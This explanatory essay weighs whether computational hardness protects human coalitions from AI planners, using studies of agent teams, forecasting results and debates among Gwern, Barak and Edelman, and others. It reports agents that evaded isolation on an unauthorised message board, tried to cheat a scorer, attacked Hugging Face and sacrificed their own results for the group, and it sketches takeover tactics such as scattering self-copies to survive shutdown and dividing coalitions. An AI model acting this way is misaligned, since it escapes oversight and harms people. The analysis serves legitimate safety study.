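Planning for teammates who see different things is NEXP-hard in the worst case, but teams of AI agents can fail at much easier problems. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

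No program could meet both the safety goal and the savings goal. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose, and teams usually gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How well a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

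Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, where everyone assumes a problem is someone else's job. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice it was harming patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjusting for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where these behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

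Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's work, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

Computational hardness can't explain the gap, since one copy of the same model did better alone. Missing information isn't a good explanation either, because every agent could run the finished program and see the results. But the experiment measured which trade-off a team chose, so it doesn't show that teams are worse at planning in general.

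### Agents that serve different people

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but share a limited resource. It compared them with a single coordinator that served everyone, using five models and 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs of each.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small to run all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a share of the maximum possible value.

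| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can talk | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't talk | 7% | 2% |

Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams did worse because a smaller share of their agents ever did anything. In teams of 4, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents did something, but in teams of 16 only 10% and 25% did. Computational hardness could also make larger teams do worse, but here the researchers could compute the best schedule exactly by checking the possible combinations of jobs. Adding a leader that told the others which jobs mattered most let teams of 4 and 8 beat the single coordinator, though teams of 16 still did worse than it.

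Another setting was designed to separate failures caused by missing information from failures to act. Agents for urgent patients had to get them appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's routine appointment. Sometimes a patient's agent heard all the relevant facts in one call, and sometimes the facts were spread across several calls. The table shows how many percentage points the teams' success rate fell below the coordinator's.

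| Model | Gap with facts together | Gap with facts scattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For the two GPT models, nearly all of the gap appeared only when the facts were scattered, so getting information to the right agent was the main difficulty. For Opus 5, scattering the facts made little difference. In 80% of the scattered cases where an Opus 5 team failed an urgent patient, some agent had all the facts by the end. The agents often booked a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Firmer instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

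Agents sometimes did better with less communication. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that couldn't message one another scored 81.0%, while those that could scored 69.5%. The agents without messaging could still read shared notes about each patient, which may have been enough to coordinate.

Messages also have to arrive in time. When agents placed group orders for food or travel, the agent making the final order had almost always been sent the key request, but it had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of them succeeded. Rerunning them without the rule fixed 46%, so the rule helped, but part of the improvement was due to chance.

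### About 1,200 agents on a message board

The largest known case of AI agents coordinating began in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and tried to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

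Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together to find a way to cheat the scoring system. One agent became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split up and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had worked on something that came from this coordinator. The agents developed rules about who owned a piece of work and when others should stop. Some ruined their own chances of passing the test to gather information for the group.

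These agents coordinated much better than the nine-agent teams or the sixteen-agent budget groups. One likely reason is that they had the same goal and could share what they learned, so they were closer to a single merged agent, for which planning is easier. They were also self-selected, since most of the agents OpenAI launched never used the board. They still duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict, and METR couldn't determine how much of their cooperation helped and how much was a distraction.

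The agents reached several milestones that METR thinks a lone agent probably couldn't have reached, but they didn't find a general way to cheat the scoring system during the period METR studied. Within hours they had found a way to produce the answers they needed, but they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't switched on. Knowing that it was off would have helped them more than better planning ability.

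The incident shows that a large number of AI agents can organise themselves without anyone designing the team. It provides much less evidence about whether they could outplan people who were responding to them. For most of the week, the agents were exploring computer systems rather than predicting the moves of an organised opponent. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, but many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running the day before, for reasons METR couldn't establish. We don't know how well the group would have adapted if the defenders had responded before those agents stopped.

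## Arguments over whether hardness protects human coalitions

The case that hardness protects people joins the theorems to claims about how much intelligence is worth. Gwern reconstructs a general version in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Applied to a coalition, it goes like this:

1. To outplan a large coalition, an AI has to find the best plan against all the ways its members might respond.
2. That problem is intractable, so any planner can solve only small cases of it.
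3. A far more intelligent planner can therefore solve only slightly larger cases than people can.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly better results.
5. Slightly better results never add up to a decisive advantage.

If all five premises are true, a large coalition is safe from being outplanned. If any is false, the argument fails, although the coalition might still be safe for other reasons.

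### Naam and Myhrvold on hard problems

The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, used complexity to argue that an AI couldn't rapidly redesign itself into something godlike. Naam's main example was computational chemistry, which is still difficult even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Naam also considered what would happen if the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence. In that case, Naam calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own level.

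Gwern replies that Naam's claim can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. Naam also assumed a fixed amount of computing power, but a capable AI could acquire more. These objections don't refute the idea of diminishing returns, though. Returns diminish more severely for exponential problems, where even a much faster planner can handle only slightly larger inputs.

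Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers, so people who work on them needn't fear for their jobs, at least for now. Gwern points out that chess and Go, Myhrvold's own examples of what AI does well, are hard in the same formal sense. AI can therefore overtake people even in a field full of intractable problems. It has since done the kind of work Myhrvold had in mind, including finding the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

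### Barak and Edelman on long horizons

Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at many tasks, including engineering and hacking, but they doubt that it will have a large advantage at strategy that spans years. Their reasons concern uncertainty more than complexity classes.

They compare strategy to weather forecasting. Over a few days, a sophisticated model does much better than a simple rule. Further ahead, its errors grow until it does no better than the long-run average, and improving the model no longer helps. They expect the same of societies, where many hard-to-predict agents affect one another. They cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises people to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

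Long horizons also make training harder. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only at the end, the program may learn nothing from most attempts. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end. The program then has a 35% chance of getting through 10 steps, but only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through 100. A planner in the real world can't return to an earlier position and try another move, as a Go program can.

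Barak and Edelman add that the AI's opponents would have AI too. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Barak and Edelman doubt that a board would trust an AI with a ten-year strategy whose only justification is an exponentially large tree of moves and countermoves, because the board couldn't judge it in advance as it could an engineer's bridge design. In their view, the human-led firm would get most of the benefits of AI, and the all-AI firm would have little or no advantage over it.

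One reader who commented beneath the essay argued that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that every such plan fails. This is a fair objection to the essay's confident title, though the AI would also have to recognise a good plan before acting on it. Another commenter thought Barak and Edelman had misclassified the professions, since scientists may follow programmes that take decades, as when Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture that Grigori Perelman later completed, while many companies plan mainly for the next quarter.

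### What chief executives' test scores show

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared the careers of Swedish men with their earlier scores on the army's cognitive test for recruits. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
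| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Parliamentarians | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower average scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

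This inference is weak because companies select for many qualities at once. Suppose success depended equally on 16 unrelated traits, and companies hired only people in the top 0.1% overall. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean overall, but only a quarter of that, 0.84, on any single trait. The large-company executives' score is almost exactly this. So the data are consistent with cognitive ability mattering as much as any other trait, and even with more of it always helping. Average scores also rise with company size, although that may only reflect how large companies recruit.

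Given how much executives earn, Barak and Edelman find it implausible that companies are making a mistake by not hiring cleverer ones. But very able people may be rare or prefer other work.

The range of ability is a bigger problem. Gwern argues that people differ very little in absolute terms, yet these small differences have large effects on their lives. The Swedish scores come only from people within that narrow range, so we can't infer from them how much a planner far outside it would gain. They do support the more modest claim that cognitive ability is only one of several things a leader needs. An AI without trusted relationships or legal authority might need a very large cognitive advantage to compensate.

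### Narayanan and Kapoor on the limits of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that people are already close to the limit of possible performance on some strategic tasks. They think games are misleading because those like chess reward fast calculation, which is rarely what matters elsewhere. Many real events contain irreducible error, meaning randomness that no skill can remove.

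They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that existing persuasion tests provide little evidence about the second prediction because the stakes are too low. In one test, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which would go to charity.

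These predictions support premise 3 without relying on a theorem, because if the best human teams are already near the limit, a much more intelligent planner has little room to do better. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, says both predictions are already false or soon will be.

### Whether a planner has to solve the hard problem

The first two premises are true only if the planner needs the best plan, in the worst case, for the problem as the theorist defined it. Gwern lists several ways to avoid these requirements, including accepting approximate answers, using randomised algorithms, and specialising in the cases the planner meets. Poker and Stratego programs do all three, and they beat people without solving the full game.

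A planner can also change the problem. Self-driving cars use laser sensors instead of human-like vision, and warehouse owners paint lines on the floor so that robots can find their way. Gwern's best example comes from Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency. The agency often didn't need to break strong ciphers, because it planted bugs in computers while they were in the post, tapped Google's private cables and hacked the devices where people wrote their messages.

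In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues that to defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones humans evolved. They wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly.

lazygraduatestudent, a complexity theorist who debated Gwern online, partly disagrees with the essay but accepts this point. Take the problem of working out who wins from a randomly chosen Go position. It may be so hard that a quantum computer the size of the galaxy couldn't solve it before the end of the universe. An AI could still crush every human player, because people can't solve the problem either. Gwern objects that this leaves Naam's position open, since two players who both fall far short of perfection might be equally good. That is a reasonable objection, so complexity theory can't settle which side would win. The evidence has to come from contests, and at poker, Stratego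 and Go the programs were far from perfect but much better than people.

Gwern and lazygraduatestudent disagree about how often a planner can avoid hard problems. Gwern thinks it usually can, but lazygraduatestudent thinks that hard problems arise naturally and that some can't be avoided. Predicting exactly how the world will respond to political manoeuvres might be one of these. On lazygraduatestudent's view, we should think of a very advanced AI as an extremely fast person rather than a god.

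### Unpredictable is different from intractable

Barak and Edelman's argument and the hardness theorems concern different obstacles to prediction, with different remedies, but they are easy to confuse because both imply that a planner can't foresee what a coalition will do.

| Obstacle | Example | Would more computing power help? | Would better information help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intractability | Finding the winner from a random Go position | Yes, but very slowly | No, the whole board is visible |
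| Chaos | Weather a month ahead | Only up to a point | Yes, but each extra day costs more |
| Missing information | A coalition's secret coin toss | No | Yes, one informer is enough |

If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements 1,000 times more accurate let a planner forecast only about ten days further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Extra computing power adds nothing once measurement error is the main source of forecast error, and these limits would hold even if P equalled NP.

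Unpredictability therefore supports premise 3 better than complexity theory does, because a new algorithm could refute a complexity conjecture but couldn't reveal the result of a future coin toss.

Gwern cites a remark usually attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. If an AI can't control a chaotic system, Gwern argues, it's hard to see how people could use that system to protect themselves. A coalition can sometimes protect itself by choosing at random, but no one controls most of the chaos in politics or markets, and it could harm either side.

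Unpredictability also doesn't stop a planner from gambling. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and failure has no consequences, the planner has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. People are safer if they notice failed attempts and respond by shutting the planner down. A plan that is too complicated to calculate in advance needs testing, which takes time and might attract attention.

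### Forecasting tournaments and the ceiling on skill

Forecasting provides the most direct evidence on whether intelligence has diminishing returns. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) accepts that there is a limit to how predictable societies are but notes that nobody knows where it is.

AI appears to have caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment (2026), in *Not So Fast*, objects that AI systems that kept improving were compared with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions,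 so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and bots answer the same questions each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores for the best bots as a team, where zero would mean a tie with the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
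| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but a year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), thought they were close. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first.

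Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI might match trained people at forecasting but would not meaningfully outperform them, so a tie doesn't clearly refute them. A tie could mean that both have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy, or that AI is passing through the human level as it improves. The second explanation is more likely because AI has improved quickly and because four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer. If that wasn't luck, the bots still have room to improve.

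### Forecasts over longer periods

These tournaments mostly reward forecasts over weeks or months, but Barak and Edelman's claim is about years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 shorter-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Specialist knowledge apparently gave the experts no overall advantage, which fits the idea of diminishing returns. But both groups were capable, so the result doesn't show that skill in general stops mattering after three years.

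In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) tested whether more capable AI models keep their advantage when forecasting further ahead. They paused simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game where several civilisations compete, and asked 28 models to predict ranges for figures such as each civilisation's treasury or population. The rank correlation between capability and forecast accuracy was 0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse.

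The errors came mainly from the top of the ranges. More capable models detected growth and extended the trend, so their upper estimates were far too high when a war or another shock ended the growth. The same happened with real data on COVID-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. Claude Opus 4.6 identified that a currency reform could end Brazil's hyperinflation but still extended the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

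However, more capable models still did better on yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, with a correlation of 0.45. The scoring explains the difference. Suppose an epidemic ends up with 200 cases a day, and one model's high estimate is 1,000 while another's is 100,000. If the score depends on the size of the error, the second model's penalty is more than 100 times larger. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether there will be more than 500 cases a day, the penalty has a fixed maximum.

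This partly supports Barak and Edelman. Abler models lost their advantage at long horizons because they made a mistake that weaker ones avoided, not because all the models had reached a limit on what anyone could predict. Developers might be able to correct that mistake. Telling the models which country's COVID-19 data they were looking at restored the abler ones' advantage, though naming the subject didn't help with hyperinflation. Abler models also kept their advantage at the same long horizon in simulated data that grew in a straight line before a crash, so the length of the horizon alone didn't cause the loss.

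The failure would still matter in a conflict, because the growth in an AI's early successes could plausibly break suddenly when people notice and respond.

A planner also needs to forecast what would happen if it took a particular action, which most forecasting tournaments don't test. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year ago. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions and expected gradual improvement. AI can check many more combinations of factors than people can, since ten yes-or-no factors make only 1,024 cases, but nobody has yet shown how well this works.

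Both AI and human forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Earlier in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open questions in mathematics) within the year, but it then solved one. A coalition that relied on forecasts to know when an AI had become dangerous might therefore find out too late.

### How small advantages add up

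Gwern rejects premises 4 and 5, arguing that competition can turn small differences into large ones. A racehorse can take the prize by winning by a fraction of a second. In chess, the number of possible lines of play grows exponentially with search depth, so more computing power deepens the search only slightly. Yet Gwern calculates from the players' ratings that the 2016 program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, Komodo would win 99.8% of five-game matches at that rate.

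Much smaller advantages can have the same effect if there are enough contests. A planner that wins each of 101 independent contests with probability 55% has about an 84% chance of winning most of them. With 1,001 contests, the chance is over 99.9%.

These calculations assume that the contests are independent and that the opponent doesn't learn. A coalition that noticed it was losing could change its methods or refuse to continue. In a single decisive contest, a 55% chance of winning leaves a 45% chance of losing. Premise 5 is therefore most believable where people can detect and stop a series of small losses, and least believable where the losses look unrelated.

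### Ways to avoid predicting the coalition

Premise 1 assumes that the planner has to work through the coalition's possible responses. The planner might not have to if it acts quickly, divides the members or has enough resources.

If a coalition needs a day to agree on a response and the planner can finish in an hour, the planner has to predict only what people and automatic defences will do separately in that hour. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that speed matters in few real tasks, and that people can build narrow automated tools for those. They recommend fail-safes and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a limit. A coalition could prepare such responses in advance, but fixed rules are easier to study and exploit. The coalition could partly solve this by randomising its responses, as in the inspection game.

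A planner can shrink the problem by dividing the coalition. If 100 people have two options each, a planner that approaches them separately has 200 individual options to consider, instead of every combination of their responses. If the coalition needs 60 members to act, persuading 41 to stay out is enough to stop it. The main obstacle is then persuasion rather than computation. Barak and Edelman are sceptical that intelligence helps much with persuasion, which they compare to talking a dog out of a bone. Tests in the game Diplomacy give them some support, since people adopted suggestions from the AI Cicero only about half as often as other people's. But a planner could also offer money or make threats, though members who compared notes could discover what it was doing.

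With enough resources, a planner may not need to predict what the coalition will do. Suppose an AI puts copies of itself on ten servers chosen at random from 1,000, and the coalition shuts down half of the 1,000 without knowing where the copies are. The AI can calculate, without modeling any of its opponents, that its chance of losing all ten copies is about 1 in 1,000.

The AI would first have to get access to the servers, however. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore focus on keeping capable systems from gaining power, for example by giving each one only the access its task requires. Barak and Edelman similarly suggest that people could use AI to build software with mathematically verified security. If the AI has to gather resources slowly while people are watching for it, it again has to plan around their responses. If people give it the resources at the start, the difficulty of planning offers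 them much less protection.

### What a coalition gains from size and secrecy

A large coalition is more likely than a small one to notice a threat. If each of 100 people has an independent 2% chance of spotting a covert plan, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. But a large coalition also has more trouble keeping its own secrets, because any member might leak them.

Large groups also pool information. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current market price with the question. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that 442 entrants scored worse than the price alone and none reliably beat it. So even very capable systems struggled to improve on the traders' collective judgement.

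But a planner can choose where to compete. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander recounts meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such a trader only needs to find some questions where the price is wrong. An AI looking for a coalition's weak points could be just as selective.

Encryption is the clearest case of people deliberately using hardness to protect themselves. lazygraduatestudent suggests that people could communicate safely using simple devices that run only a text editor and a standard cipher, connected by a wire. An AI would then have to break the cipher or get physical access to a device. Gwern replies that an AI could get that access, perhaps by sending a drone to pick up electronic signals or the sound of typing, and that preventing it is easier to recommend than to do.

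Both sides have a point. Encryption can force the planner to act in the physical world, which is slower and easier to notice, but it doesn't make a coalition safe. It hides only what people say to one another, so a planner could still watch what they do and learn their habits unless they randomise their behaviour.

### The coalition's own AI

The strongest part of Barak and Edelman's case may be that people would have AI on their side. The programmer George Hotz makes a related point in *there is no hard takeoff* (2023). Hedge funds already train huge models on past share prices, so anyone hoping to get rich with such a model would need it to predict all the other computers in the market too. A planner facing a coalition with good AI would have the same difficulty.

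This helps only if people still contribute something, or if their AI can do the planning for them. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but that the people probably became unnecessary. They expect strategy to be different because the world is less predictable than chess. If they are wrong, the coalition would have to hand its long-term planning to an AI, and its safety would depend on whether it could trust that AI.

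They expected AI trained on short, separate tasks to be safe in this respect. For example, they saw no reason to fear that an AI programmer that also writes its own tests would deliberately write a faulty one, accepting a low score on one task to earn high scores later, because training rewards each task separately. The agents on the unauthorised message board are a partial counterexample, since some of them gave up their own chances of passing a test to help the group. These agents acted over days, not years, but their behaviour suggests that short tasks don't guarantee short-term goals.

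Barak, who now works on OpenAI's alignment team, writes in *State of AI safety* (2026) that capabilities are still improving exponentially. Barak sees a role for models that monitor other models, which the 2022 essay also proposed, but says that models remain vulnerable to deliberate attack and that society isn't ready for AI. Both problems matter for a coalition that relies on AI, because an opponent could attack its monitors. If the monitors are copies of the same model, one successful attack might work on all of them.
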